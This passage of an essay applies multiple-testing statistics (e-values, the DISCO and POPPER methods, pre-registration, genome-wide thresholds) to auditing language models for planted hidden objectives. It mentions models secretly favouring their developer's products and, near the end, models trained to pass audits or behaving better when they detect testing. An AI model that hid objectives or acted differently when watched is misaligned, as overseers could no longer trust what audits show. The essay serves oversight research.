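| B | 4 | 3 | 40% | 3.97 | 3.7 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A beats B only if finding one more real objective outweighs reporting about 95 more false ones. That could be true for a shortlist but not for a published accusation, where even *c* = 1 may be too lenient.

The detection rate and the false-accusation rate should also be reported separately, because half of the models in this example have hidden objectives and the share among real models is probably lower. B found 40% of planted objectives and accused 10% of clean models. If one real model in 100 had a hidden objective, B would accuse an average of 0.4 guilty models and 9.9 clean ones per 100 audited, so about 96% of its accusations would be wrong.

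Measuring a low false-accusation rate takes many clean models. Even an auditor who made no false accusations would need to examine 59 clean models to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. AuditBench's training recipe suggests an easy way to make them. Half of its models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Researchers could train each control only on ordinary conversations, using a different set for each, and then give the controls the same kind of training against confessing that AuditBench's models received.

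## Testing candidates while the search is still running

An investigator agent usually tests one candidate, looks at the result, and then decides whether to ask more questions, reword the candidate or move on. An ordinary p-value assumes that the auditor chose both the candidate and the number of replies without looking at the results, and testing this way breaks both assumptions.

Medical statisticians studied the problem because doctors want to look at a trial's results before it ends. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) considers researchers who compare two identical treatments and test at the 0.05 level after every batch of patients. Their chance of finding a difference is 8% after two tests, 14% after five, 19% after ten and 53% after 1,000. With unlimited data it is 100%, so an agent that keeps asking about browsers until *p* falls below 0.05 will eventually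 find a preference in a model that has none. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online product experiments, found error rates more than double the intended level with 10,000 observations.

Researchers who plan their looks in advance can compensate with a stricter threshold. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes McPherson's calculation that ten tests at a threshold of 1.07% give an overall false-positive rate of 5%. *Group sequential analysis of marked point processes* describes another standard design, by O'Brien and Fleming, which sets stricter thresholds for early looks than for later ones. An agent that stops when it is satisfied has no planned schedule of looks from which to set such thresholds.

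Using earlier results to choose which candidate to test next makes false positives more likely, even if the agent calculates only one p-value. Suppose an agent asks a batch of questions about each of 30 false candidates, picks the most promising one, asks a second batch about it and tests the two batches together. The winner's curse inflates the first batch's result, so the combined result will pass a one-sided 0.05 test about 40% of the time. Testing the second batch alone would be valid, but it would discard the first batch's data, and the agent would need a new batch every time it switched candidates.

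### Evidence as winnings

E-values let an auditor keep searching while testing candidates. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair when the null is true.

In the browser example, the null hypothesis is that the rate of recommendations is 15%. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on each reply in turn. A recommendation doubles the money, and any other reply reduces it by about 18%. If the true rate is 15%, the bet is fair, because 0.15 × 2 + 0.85 × 0.824 ≈ 1.

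Seven recommendations in 20 replies turn the $1 into about $10, so the e-value is about 10. In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the gambler plays, so an auditor who wants a 5% false-positive rate should wait for an e-value of 20. These 20 replies fall short of that, even though their p-value was 0.022. The auditor can then ask 20 more questions. Seven recommendations in the new replies would raise the total to about $105, and three, the number expected from an innocent model, would reduce it to about $3. The gambler may use all the earlier replies to change the stakes, but must set them before each new reply arrives.

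*Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (2021) compares e-values with Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing proportions, on simulated pairs of data streams that both had a true rate of 10%. When researchers tested for a difference after every new observation, up to 1,000 times, the false-positive rate of Fisher's exact test rose quickly, while the rate for e-values remained bounded. Bayesian methods don't automatically solve the problem. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* calls it folklore that Bayes factors are immune to stopping rules, since this holds only for certain priors and hypotheses.

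Many tests produce only a p-value, which the auditor can convert using

*e* = κ*p*^(κ−1),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. If the null hypothesis is true and *p* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, this averages exactly 1. (The simpler formula 1/*p* doesn't work, because its average is infinite.) With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5, and a p-value of 1 becomes 0.5. The conversion throws away some evidence, since the p-value of 0.022 becomes only 3.4, while betting directly on the replies gave 10.

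The auditor combines batches by multiplying their e-values, so three batches with p-values of 0.01 give 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. Multiplying is valid if each batch's e-value would average at most 1 under the null hypothesis, whatever the earlier batches had shown. Two judges' scores of the same replies don't meet this condition, but the auditor can average their e-values instead. Wang and Ramdas (2020) point out in *False discovery rate control with e-values* that averaging is always valid.

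### Benjamini–Hochberg with e-values

Wang and Ramdas also adapted the Benjamini–Hochberg rule to e-values. With *m* candidates and a target false discovery rate of α, their rule finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th largest e-value is at least *m*/(α*k*), and reports the *k* candidates with the largest e-values. The table shows what the rule requires with ten candidates, a 10% target, a single p-value for each candidate, and κ set to 0.5.

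| Candidates reported | E-value each must reach | Equivalent p-value | Ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.000025 | 0.01 | 0.0034 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.000625 | 0.05 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.0025 | 0.10 | 0.034 |

A lone finding needs a p-value 400 times smaller than under the ordinary rule, but the e-value rule works however the candidates depend on each other. The proof is short. If the rule reports *R* candidates, each has an e-value *e* of at least *m*/(α*R*), so 1/*R* is at most α*e*/*m*. Each false candidate reported adds 1/*R* to the false share. The expected false share is therefore at most α/*m* times the sum of the false candidates' average e-values. Each average is at most 1, and there are at most *m* false candidates, so the expected false share is at most α. This holds even if the e-values are related,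 because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

Benjamini–Yekutieli also allows for any dependence and is much less strict, as the table shows. An auditor with a fixed list and one p-value per candidate therefore has no reason to convert to e-values. Wang and Ramdas say that converted p-values typically give no more power than the ordinary rule. E-values are worth using when evidence arrives in batches and the agent decides as it goes which candidates get another batch. They also let the auditor drop candidates from the report for any reason after seeing the results, as long as *m* still includes them.

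Part of the strictness is avoidable. With ten candidates, an e-value of 99 is no more use than an e-value of 50, because the rule has no threshold between 50 and 100, but the proof allows for the full 99. Wang and Ramdas use this slack to boost every e-value, multiplying it by a factor that depends on how e-values behave under the null hypothesis. For the table's example the factor is about 4.8, so a lone finding needs a p-value of about 0.0006 instead of 0.000025. If the candidates are positively dependent, the factor is 6.3 and the p-value 0.001. Wang and Ramdas report that factors between 1.3 and 10 are common in simple settings. The rule can still be too cautious. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that the rule's actual false discovery rate is often much lower than its target, so it misses true findings.

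### DISCO

Madras and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used e-values to control false findings in searches run by AI agents. They define a behaviour as a statistical claim about a model with a stated null hypothesis, such as "when asked to summarise a famous novel, the model writes more than 100 words at most 20% of the time". A behaviour discovery algorithm takes a target model, a family of such hypotheses and a query budget. It returns the null hypotheses it rejects within that budget.

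The five existing methods tested had false discovery rates that averaged 40% or more. The methods ranged from asking the target to describe its own behaviour to running an investigator agent that keeps a research log. No method was reliably best. In a task about recipe lengths, adaptive red teaming (writing new edge-case prompts in response to earlier replies) had an estimated false discovery rate of 83% when a Gemini model ran the search and 8% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The investigator agent's estimated rate was 19% with the Gemini model and 45% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

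They first added a wrapper to these methods. The agent searches freely with half the budget. The wrapper then divides the other half equally among the candidates the agent reports, tests each on new queries, and applies the boosted e-value rule. This brought false discovery rates down to around the 10% target, but also reduced true discoveries by 36%. In the task about right-handed people in generated images, four of the five wrapped methods still had estimated false discovery rates between 17% and 29%. Madras and colleagues suspect that some of the hypotheses were too loosely worded for a valid test.

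One reason for the lost power is that the auditor has to set *m* in advance. With 900 queries in batches of 30, an agent could test up to 30 candidates, so a lone finding needs an e-value of 300 before boosting. If the agent tests only ten, 100 would have been enough. But the auditor can't replace *m* with the number tested, because an agent might stop proposing candidates as soon as one looked good. A false candidate that scored well by chance could then end the search early and lower the threshold it had to meet.

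DISCO, their new algorithm, makes it safe to use the number of candidates tested by restricting what the agent knows while it searches:

1. Every candidate starts with an e-value of 1.
2. A selector, which is a language model, chooses an earlier candidate or proposes a new one. The first time a candidate comes up, an agent fixes its statistical test and baseline before anyone writes a prompt.
3. A separate model writes a batch of new prompts. It receives the task description, the candidate and the prompts already used for that candidate, but no results.
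4. The target answers, a judge marks the replies and the test gives a p-value.
5. The system multiplies the candidate's e-value by κ*p*^(κ−1).
6. The system records which range, or bin, the e-value is in. In the experiments there were three bins, with edges at 0.99 and 50. The system freezes a candidate that reaches 50 or has had three batches, and abandons one that falls below 0.99.
7. When the budget runs out, the system applies the boosted e-value rule, with *m* equal to the number of candidates it tested.

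The selector is given each candidate's wording, number of batches and bins, but never the target's replies or the exact e-values. So once the bins are known, a false candidate's exact e-value contains no further information about how many other candidates the agent went on to test. This allows the proof to use the actual number.

DISCO has two guarantees. One holds before the search begins, and in its unboosted form it is

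FDR ≤ α*E* + *M* × *P*.

For a false candidate that has never reached the freezing level, *E* is the largest average e-value after any permitted number of batches. *P* is the chance that a false candidate reaches that level, and *M* is the most candidates the agent could test. Suppose α is 5%, *M* is 30 and each candidate gets at most three batches. With κ = 0.5 and freezing at 200, *E* is about 1 and *P* is 0.00006, so the bound is 5.2%. With κ = 0.2 and freezing at 50, *E* is 0.75 but *P* is 0.0026, and the bound rises to about 12% (or 7% with a more careful calculation). To guarantee 5% with the second pair of settings, the auditor would have to run the final rule at 2.6%.

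The other guarantee, which Madras and colleagues used in their experiments, depends on what happened in a particular run. It limits the expected false share to at most 10% if no false candidate reached the freezing level. The chance that one did was at most about 4% on average in the text tasks and 2% in the image tasks. The guarantee doesn't limit the false share in runs where one did, so the overall limit is closer to 12–14% than to 10%.

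### Five tasks

Madras and colleagues set the agents five tasks:

- finding dishes for which a model's English recipe is shorter than its French one more than 10% of the time;
- finding contested topics on which a model often answers without hedging words;
- finding prompts that affect how often an image model draws orange cats;
- finding activities that affect how often it draws right-handed people;
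- finding patterns that a model completes symmetrically more, or less, than 90% of the time.

Each search had 400 to 900 queries. The table gives averages per search. Every method except the unwrapped agent and the simple threshold had a target false discovery rate of 10%. A true discovery is one that passed a later replication test.

| Method | True discoveries, text | Estimated false share, text | True discoveries, images | Estimated false share, images |
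|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent | 4.0 | 27% | 3.5 | 53% |
| Investigator agent with wrapper | 3.0 | 2% | 2.4 | 10% |
| Batch-by-batch search with *m* fixed in advance | 4.4 | 1% | 4.1 | under 1% |
| DISCO | 7.1 | under 1% | 6.9 | 1% |
| Simple threshold: report any e-value of 10 | 7.9 | 1% | 5.9 | 1% |

DISCO made over 60% more true discoveries than the similar search that fixed *m* in advance. Its results average two versions, a three-bin version that hid the replies and exact e-values from the selector and one that showed them. Hiding this information didn't reduce the number of true discoveries. The three-bin version averaged 8.9 on the text tasks and 7.0 on the image tasks, compared with 5.3 and 6.8 for the other version.

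DISCO did badly on the symmetry task, averaging only one true discovery. The investigator agent, which used no statistical test, averaged 2.3, but about 40% of its reports on this task were false. DISCO's batches on this task had 50 queries each, so a budget of 400 queries allowed only eight batches.

The simple threshold reports any candidate as soon as its e-value reaches 10, without correcting for the number of candidates. It did about as well as DISCO on the five tasks, and Madras and colleagues suggest it as an option for people who don't need a guarantee. But it seems a poor choice for finding hidden objectives. Without a correction, the share of reported candidates that are false depends on how many candidates are real, and real patterns were common in these five tasks. In a simulation where real patterns were rare, the simple threshold exceeded the target rate and DISCO did not. A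 search for hidden objectives is probably more like the simulation.

### How they decided what was true

Nobody has a complete list of a model's behaviours, so Madras and colleagues relied on replication with 100 new queries. The agent that wrote them had not seen the search history and tried to disprove each claim as well as support it. A claim counted as verified if its p-value was at most 0.05.

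The check exposed some confident mistakes. When asked to describe itself, one image model predicted that it would fail on dense patterns or dark backgrounds more than 10% of the time, but it succeeded on 99 of 100 such tests. However, if a kind of dish had a true rate of 15%, compared with the recipe task's baseline of 10%, the check would fail to verify this real pattern 57% of the time.

The estimated false shares therefore come from the Storey estimator instead. A false candidate's p-value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so half of false candidates should have p-values above 0.5. If four of 20 findings do, the estimate is eight false findings, or 40%. The estimator tends to overcount when the true effect runs opposite to the claim, because nearly all of those candidates' p-values are above 0.5. On the topics task, the estimated false share for self-description was 100%,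 although about one claim in nine passed replication. On average, the two measures mostly agreed.

Replication used the same models as the search to write and answer prompts, so an error those models shared could pass both stages. The tasks also concerned ordinary tendencies, and nobody had planted a hidden objective in the targets.

### Testing the assumptions

DISCO assumes that a reply depends only on the current prompt, not on earlier queries. A fixed model that starts every conversation afresh satisfies this. If an investigator agent holds a long conversation, the auditor can treat the whole conversation as one query, but not each turn. The assumption fails if a service remembers earlier chats or the developer updates the model during the audit. It could also fail if signs of testing in one query changed the target's replies to later ones.

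The p-value for each batch must also be valid, but one model writes all 30 prompts, and closely related prompts can make p-values too small. The error grows when e-values are multiplied across batches. If a false candidate's e-value averages 1.3 per batch instead of 1, the product averages 2.2 after three batches. Wang and Ramdas show that the limit on the false discovery rate grows in proportion, so a nominal 10% would become 22% if every candidate had this problem. A few faulty e-values in a long list matter less. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) notes that the rule still works if the false candidates' average e-values add up to no more than the total number of candidates.

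The most doubtful assumption is that a hypothesis means the same thing whoever writes the prompts. To test "the target favours its developer's products when users mention work", one prompt writer might produce requests for office software, where a recommendation is natural, while another might produce complaints about commuting. Results from one set of prompts are not evidence about the other, so multiplying their e-values would combine two different claims as if they were one. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that a hypothesis may not generalise beyond its prompt generator, and leave the question to future work. They asked agents for detailed hypotheses and fixed the statistical test, but neither step fixes the prompts. An auditor should also freeze the instructions for writing prompts, and replicate important findings with a different model writing them.

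A reworded hypothesis has the same problem, so it must start again with an e-value of 1 and count as another candidate. Madras and colleagues list modified hypotheses and reused data among the cases their method doesn't yet handle.

### One objective, many implications

DISCO looks for many behaviours, but an auditor who already suspects one broad objective needs a way to combine different tests of it. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system for testing scientific hypotheses such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2". One agent proposes things that should be true if the gene has no such role. A checker rejects irrelevant proposals, and another agent tests the rest on data and calculates a p-value for each. POPPER converts the p-values to e-values, multiplies them, and accepts the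 original hypothesis when the product reaches 1/α, which is 10 at the 10% level.

In the ZAP70 example, the first test had a p-value of 1, which halved the evidence to 0.5. The second had a p-value of 0.0088 and raised it to 2.67. The third produced no result, and the fourth, with a p-value of 0.00047, took the total to 30.8. (It would have been 61 if the third test had not counted as a p-value of 1.)

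Testing candidates while the search is still running is valid under three conditions. First, if the main null hypothesis is true, every smaller null hypothesis must also be true. Second, the agent must choose each test before seeing the data for it, so POPPER shows the agent only the names and descriptions of the columns. Third, the decision to stop can depend only on data already used.

Huang and colleagues measured false positives by scrambling the columns of real datasets. With the nominal rate set at 10%, POPPER's false-positive rate was between 8% and 10% on three benchmarks, and it confirmed between 58% and 64% of the true hypotheses. Combining the p-values with Fisher's method instead gave false-positive rates between 17% and 31%. Without the relevance checker, the rate rose to 34% on one benchmark. When Claude Haiku 3.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 3.5, the rate reached 78%. The mathematics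 is the same for both models, so the weaker one, Haiku, evidently didn't produce valid tests.

An auditor could use POPPER to test the hypothesis that a model favours its developer's products by checking how it treats browsers, phones and AI assistants in turn. The first condition is the one most likely to fail. A model with no hidden objective might still recommend its developer's browser unusually often because its training data praised that browser. The null hypothesis about the browser would then be false even though the null hypothesis about the objective was true, and POPPER would count the browser result as evidence of an objective. The method therefore suits claims about a broad pattern of behaviour better than claims about why the pattern exists. Even on scientific questions, Huang and colleagues traced 17% of the failures they analysed to tests that didn't follow from the main hypothesis.

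### Reusing held-out replies

DISCO and POPPER both need new data for each test. An auditor with only a fixed archive of transcripts must reuse the held-out ones, and each reuse leaks a little information about them into the search.

Dwork and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, limit what leaks from the held-out data with an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst never sees the held-out data and can only ask questions, such as how often the target favours its developer when users mention work. Thresholdout calculates the answer on both the exploration data and the held-out data. If the two roughly agree, it returns the exploration answer, which reveals almost nothing new. If they differ by more than a noisy threshold, it returns the held-out answer plus random noise and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.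 An agent can therefore ask a great many questions, as long as few of its candidates look good because of chance patterns in the exploration data.

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) studies the general problem of keeping results valid when each analysis depends on earlier ones. Thresholdout's protection comes from differential privacy, a limit on how much any single record can affect the answers. Its privacy parameter is 2*B*/(σ*n*), where *B* is the budget, σ sets the amount of noise and *n* is the number of held-out records; smaller values give stronger protection. With a budget of ten, a σ of 0.05 and 10,000 held-out transcripts, the parameter is 0.04, so changing one transcript can alter the probability of any set of answers by at most 4%. With 400 transcripts it is 1, and changing one transcript can multiply that probability by 2.7. Noise of around 5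 percentage points would also hide many of the modest effects that an auditor wants to find, so Thresholdout is best suited to large archives.

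## What psychology and genomics do about the problem

Psychologists and geneticists have both published many findings that later failed to replicate. Psychologists responded by trying to limit the search, fixing the hypothesis and the analysis before anyone sees the data. Geneticists test everything they can measure, but they require much stronger evidence for each finding and then try to replicate it in other people.

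The problem was large in psychology and neighbouring fields. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Most of the replications were almost certain to detect an effect of the original size, but only 55% of the claims and 49% of the papers replicated. The median effect size fell from 0.25 to 0.10 in the replications.

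### Fixing the plan in advance

To pre-register a study, a researcher writes down the hypothesis, the variables, the sample size, the rules for excluding people and the statistical test, then deposits this plan in a public archive that records the date and prevents later edits. The researcher then collects the data, runs the planned test and reports the result. A researcher who follows the plan has no forking paths, and can still report other analyses if the paper labels them exploratory.

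Usually nobody reviews the plan. A stricter version, the registered report, began at the journal *Cortex* in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it. *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025), a guide for neuropsychologists, describes how it works:

1. The authors submit their question, methods and analysis plan before collecting any data.
2. Reviewers and an editor decide whether the study could answer a worthwhile question.
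3. If they approve, the journal promises to publish the paper however the results turn out, provided that the authors follow the plan.
4. The authors collect the data and add the results. They can make only minor changes to the plan, with the editor's permission, but they can add exploratory analyses.

This also deals with publication bias, since the journal can't reject the paper for finding nothing.

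### Fewer positive results

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% success rate can't be an accurate record of everything psychologists tested, unless their studies were far more powerful than usual. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with 80% power would succeed only 80% of the time. The 44% rate is more plausible, because with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, we would expect it if about half the hypotheses were true (0.52 × 0.80 + 0.48 × 0.05 ≈ 0.44).

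Scheel and colleagues think that less publication bias, fewer false positives or both could plausibly explain the gap. But researchers chose which of the two formats to use. A researcher who doubts a hypothesis has a good reason to choose the format that guarantees publication, and that alone would lower that format's success rate. Better evidence is scarce. *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research* (2025) reviewed 105 studies of reforms of all kinds, and only five were randomised experiments.

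Pre-registration without the review may achieve less. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (2026), an evaluation of sports science, found that researchers had pre-registered only 10% of eligible papers. The pre-registered papers supported their hypotheses less often than the others, but by a negligible amount.

### Plans that researchers didn't follow

One reason may be that researchers often depart from their plans without saying so. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined the first papers to earn a "Preregistered" badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. They found 38 plans but could check only 27. They couldn't tell which document was the final plan for four of the others, and the remaining seven lacked something basic, usually the statistical analysis.

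Of the 27 studies, two followed their plans exactly and one disclosed every change. The other 24 had at least one change that the paper didn't fully disclose. The table shows the three parts of the plan that changed most often.

| Part of the plan | No change | All changes disclosed | Some change undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 16 | 6 | 5 |
| Exclusion rules | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| Statistical analysis | 9 | 5 | 13 |

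Some of these changes were trivial. One team planned to test 80 children, tested 81 by mistake and said so. But exclusions and statistical models are exactly the kind of choice that can turn a null result into a positive one. The count may also be too low, because Claesen and colleagues gave the papers the benefit of the doubt when a plan was vague. (They disclose that they didn't pre-register their own study.)

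Researchers in other fields do little better. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only 28% of the papers checked had no undisclosed changes from the plan. In sports science, more than two-thirds of the pre-registered studies contained a hypothesis that wasn't in the plan.

Changing a plan is often the right decision, for instance when the data violate an assumption of the planned test, but admitting the change can make readers trust the study less. *Registered report*, a survey of psychology researchers, found that 45% of those who had never pre-registered a study worried that departing from a plan would damage the study's credibility. Among those who had pre-registered one, 17% said this had happened to them. Software such as *RegCheck* (2026), which compares a registration with the finished paper, should make undisclosed changes easier to find.

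### A retraction over pre-registration

Readers can also trust a study because of a pre-registration that doesn't exist. *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023) reported a replication rate of 86% for 16 new findings and credited practices such as pre-registration and large samples. Its coauthors included the executive director of the Center for Open Science, which promotes pre-registration.

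*Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, the critique that led to an investigation, pointed out that Protzko and colleagues' project originally set out to study whether effects shrink as scientists keep investigating them, not to measure replicability. Their paper said that its replicability analyses were pre-registered, but the critics found that they weren't. According to the blog post *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023), a week after the critics asked, Protzko and colleagues still couldn't say whether the analyses matched any registration.

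The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Its notice cites the missing pre-registration and says the researchers chose outcome measures and analyses "with knowledge of the data". In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, Jessica Hullman (2024) describes reviewing the paper for the investigation. The paper also claimed that its pilot studies were pre-registered, but when she searched for those pre-registrations she found only a handful. The paper had passed peer review and its authors had celebrated it widely before anyone established that the plan was missing.

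### What a plan can't fix

Nosek and colleagues (2018) gave the now-standard defence of pre-registration. People who have seen the data easily mistake an explanation they came up with afterwards for a prediction, and a dated plan lets everyone tell the two apart. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) makes the same case for studies in which AI agents replace human subjects.

Lakens bases his defence on the idea of a severe test, one that would probably have gone against a claim if the claim were false. A plan helps readers judge how severe a test was, but it doesn't make the test severe. On this view, a researcher who openly changes the plan may do no harm, because readers can work out how much the change weakened the test, which they can't do if the change is undisclosed.

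Szollosi and colleagues (2020) object that registering a plan does not improve a weak theory. Suppose an auditor pre-registers the prediction that a model loyal to its developer will write longer replies about the developer's products, and the replies are longer. The p-value is valid, but the result is weak evidence of loyalty because the model may have been trained on more text about those products.

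Defenders of pre-registration can reasonably answer that it was never meant to supply good theories. Gelman, commenting on Hullman's post, argues that it helps indirectly, by making it harder to get strong-looking results from bad studies and so reducing the incentive to run them. But he worries that reformers have presented it as a way to do solid science without rethinking theory and measurement.

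### The candidate-gene studies

Genetics researchers spent a lot of money testing weak hypotheses about depression. In the 1990s and early 2000s, reading DNA was costly, so they picked a few candidate genes that seemed biologically relevant. The favourite was *SLC6A4*, which affects the brain's use of serotonin. In 2003 Caspi and colleagues reported that stressful events were more likely to lead to depression in people with a short version of part of this gene. Their paper had more than 8,000 citations by 2018. *The Genetics of Major Depression*, a review of the field as of 2013, found that researchers had tested almost 200 genes, with few robust findings.

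*No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (Border et al., 2019) tested the 18 most popular candidate genes on far more people than the original studies had.

| | People |
|---|---|
| Median study of candidate genes and environment, 2000–2009 | 345 |
| Needed for an 80% chance of detecting the strongest known variant | about 34,100 |
| Smallest sample used by Border and colleagues | 62,138 |
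| Largest sample used by Border and colleagues | 443,264 |

A study of 345 people would have had about a 6% chance of detecting even the strongest variant now known, and a 5% chance of a positive result for a variant with no effect. A positive result therefore multiplied the odds that a variant mattered by only about 1.2. Pre-registration would have reduced the number of false positives in this literature, but it couldn't have made such small studies informative.

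The published record looked much better than this. Of 103 studies of candidate genes and environment, 65% reported positive results. Results were significant in 96% of first reports of an effect, compared with 27% of replication attempts.

Border and colleagues pre-registered their analyses and used a lenient threshold of 0.05/16, which corrected for the 16 gene variants they tested but not for the many ways they tested each one. About 130 tests of direct effects gave one significant result, when chance alone would give about 0.4 on average. About 500 tests of interactions with trauma or poverty gave none. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely related to depression than other genes were.

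Supporters of candidate genes had argued that large studies miss real effects because they measure depression crudely. Border and colleagues simulated such errors and found that even if coin tosses had decided half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma records, they would almost certainly have detected effects that a study of 1,000 people had a 50% chance of finding. Their measures also detected the expected effect of childhood trauma, which raised the odds of depression by about 66%, whichever version of *SLC6A4* people carried.

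Some researchers still study candidate genes. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* (2026) reviews recent studies of how these genes interact with exercise and warns that such work has often combined modest samples with flexible analyses.

### One threshold for the whole genome

In a genome-wide association study, researchers test a million or more common variants rather than picking genes in advance. They usually accept an association only if its p-value is below 5 × 10⁻⁸.

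The number comes from a 1996 calculation by Risch and Merikangas. They imagined testing 100,000 genes with five variants each, and two versions of each variant, or a million tests. The Bonferroni correction then gives 0.05/1,000,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸. Humans have only about 20,000 genes, but researchers kept the threshold because better calculations gave similar answers. The HapMap project, which catalogued common human variants, estimated that each stretch of 500,000 DNA letters contained the equivalent of 150 independent tests, which makes 900,000 tests for a genome of three billion letters. Pe'er, Yelensky and colleagues (2008) arrived at nearly the same threshold in *Estimation of the multiple testing burden for genomewide association studies*.

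Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, took 2,989 British people from the comparison groups of a disease study, labelled half of them "patients" at random and recorded the smallest p-value among 359,491 variants. In 5% of 10,000 repeats, the smallest p-value fell below 2.2 × 10⁻⁷. They estimated that the equivalent threshold for testing every variant in the genome would be 7.2 × 10⁻⁸.

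This last step means that a study has to correct for variants it never tested. Dudbridge and Gusnanto defend it with an example. Suppose a researcher picks one variant at random, runs one test and gets a p-value of 0.05. One test needs no correction, yet it would be absurd to believe the result, because almost no variants affect any given disease. What matters is

odds that a finding is real = prior odds × power/threshold.

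The Wellcome Trust's large study of common diseases used this reasoning. It assumed that ten out of a million regions of the genome affected a disease, which gives prior odds of about 1 to 100,000. It also assumed 50% power. For a finding to be ten times more likely to be true than false, the significance threshold has to be (0.5/100,000)/10 = 5 × 10⁻⁷.

The strict threshold has worked well against chance findings. In 2008, Dudbridge and Gusnanto knew of no reported association that had passed it and later proved false. The threshold doesn't protect against bias, though. If the patients and the healthy people in a study differ in ancestry, some variants will be more common among the patients for reasons unrelated to the disease, and in a large study those variants can pass any threshold.

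The usual threshold also misses a lot. *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS* (Chen, Boehnke and colleagues, 2021) checked the results of older, smaller studies against newer, larger ones. In a study of height in about 134,000 people, the usual threshold found 157 regions, all of which the larger study confirmed. The larger study, with nearly 700,000 people, found 1,100. A threshold ten times less strict would have found 217 true regions and one false one in the smaller study. In a study of LDL cholesterol with only about 20,000 people, the same change would have added five regions, only two of them real. The larger studies included everyone in the smaller ones, so an error in the shared data could have appeared in both and been counted as confirmed.

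The right threshold depends on what researchers test. For studies that also cover rare variants, *Estimating Genome-Wide Significance for Whole-Genome Sequencing Studies* recommends using simulations to find a threshold for each study.

### Thresholds from the data, and looser ones

Researchers who breed plants and animals had been calculating the threshold from the data since the 1990s. They cross two varieties and search the offspring's genomes for regions that affect a trait such as yield. Churchill and Doerge (1994), in *Empirical Threshold Values for Quantitative Trait Mapping*, used the maximum-statistic method for this, shuffling the trait values among the offspring and leaving the genomes unchanged. They recommended at least 1,000 shuffles, or as many as 10,000 for a 1% error rate.

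In one genomics example, claiming a genetic effect at a single location required data about 22 times more likely with the effect than without it. Accounting for the search through the whole genome raised the requirement to about 320 times.

Studies of gene expression, which measure how active each gene is, generally use a less strict threshold. Chen, Boehnke and colleagues describe the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure as standard practice in searches for variants that affect expression. Like Benjamini and Hochberg, they suggest choosing the threshold according to what researchers will do next with the findings. They would keep the strict threshold when researchers plan to breed a laboratory animal to study each finding.

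### A second sample

Geneticists also try to confirm their best findings in a second group of people. They test only a few variants in that group, so the threshold can be much easier to meet. For 16 variants it is 0.05/16, or about 0.003, around 60,000 times as large as 5 × 10⁻⁸.

Border and colleagues did this with the 16 strongest regions from a genome-wide study of depression, and only three passed. The other 13 could still be real, because the effects were so small that, even with more than 115,000 people, the median chance of detecting one was 14%. Border and colleagues calculated that only two to seven regions should pass even if all 16 were real.

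### What each remedy needs

To pre-register a test, an auditor needs a hypothesis worth committing to in advance. Sometimes the auditor has one from the start. For example, a developer has an obvious incentive to make its model favour its own products, so the auditor can plan to test for that. More often the hypothesis comes out of an open-ended search, and the auditor can pre-register only the test that follows.

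The genome-wide threshold depends on having a set of candidates that someone can count. The genome is finite and the same for every laboratory, so researchers who study the same population can share one threshold, and none of them can loosen it by testing fewer variants. There is no such list of hidden objectives. An investigator agent can always write another candidate, or split one into ten. Auditors could agree on a standard list, but it would leave out any objective that nobody had thought of. Dudbridge and Gusnanto's example of a random variant applies here too. An auditor who runs a single test, on a far-fetched candidate, and gets a p-value of 0.04 still has little reason to believe that the model has that objective.

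Genomics also needs fresh samples, which auditors can get more easily. The UK Biobank, which supplied much of Border and colleagues' data, took about four years to recruit half a million people, while an auditor with access to a model can collect thousands of new replies in a day. If a behaviour rises from 2% to 6% of replies, as in the earlier example, a test at the genome-wide threshold would need only about 1,800 prompts per arm for 80% power, compared with 295 for a single test at 0.05.

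But geneticists can test a million variants on the same people, because one DNA sample from each person covers them all. If each candidate objective needs its own prompts, testing a million of them at that threshold would take about 3.6 billion replies, which is another reason to save the strict test for a short list.

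## Whether these norms suit an audit that the model may react to

Unlike gene variants, people can notice that they are being studied, so psychologists often hide the hypothesis from participants. In an audit, the developer may learn what the auditor plans to test and train the model to pass. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would.

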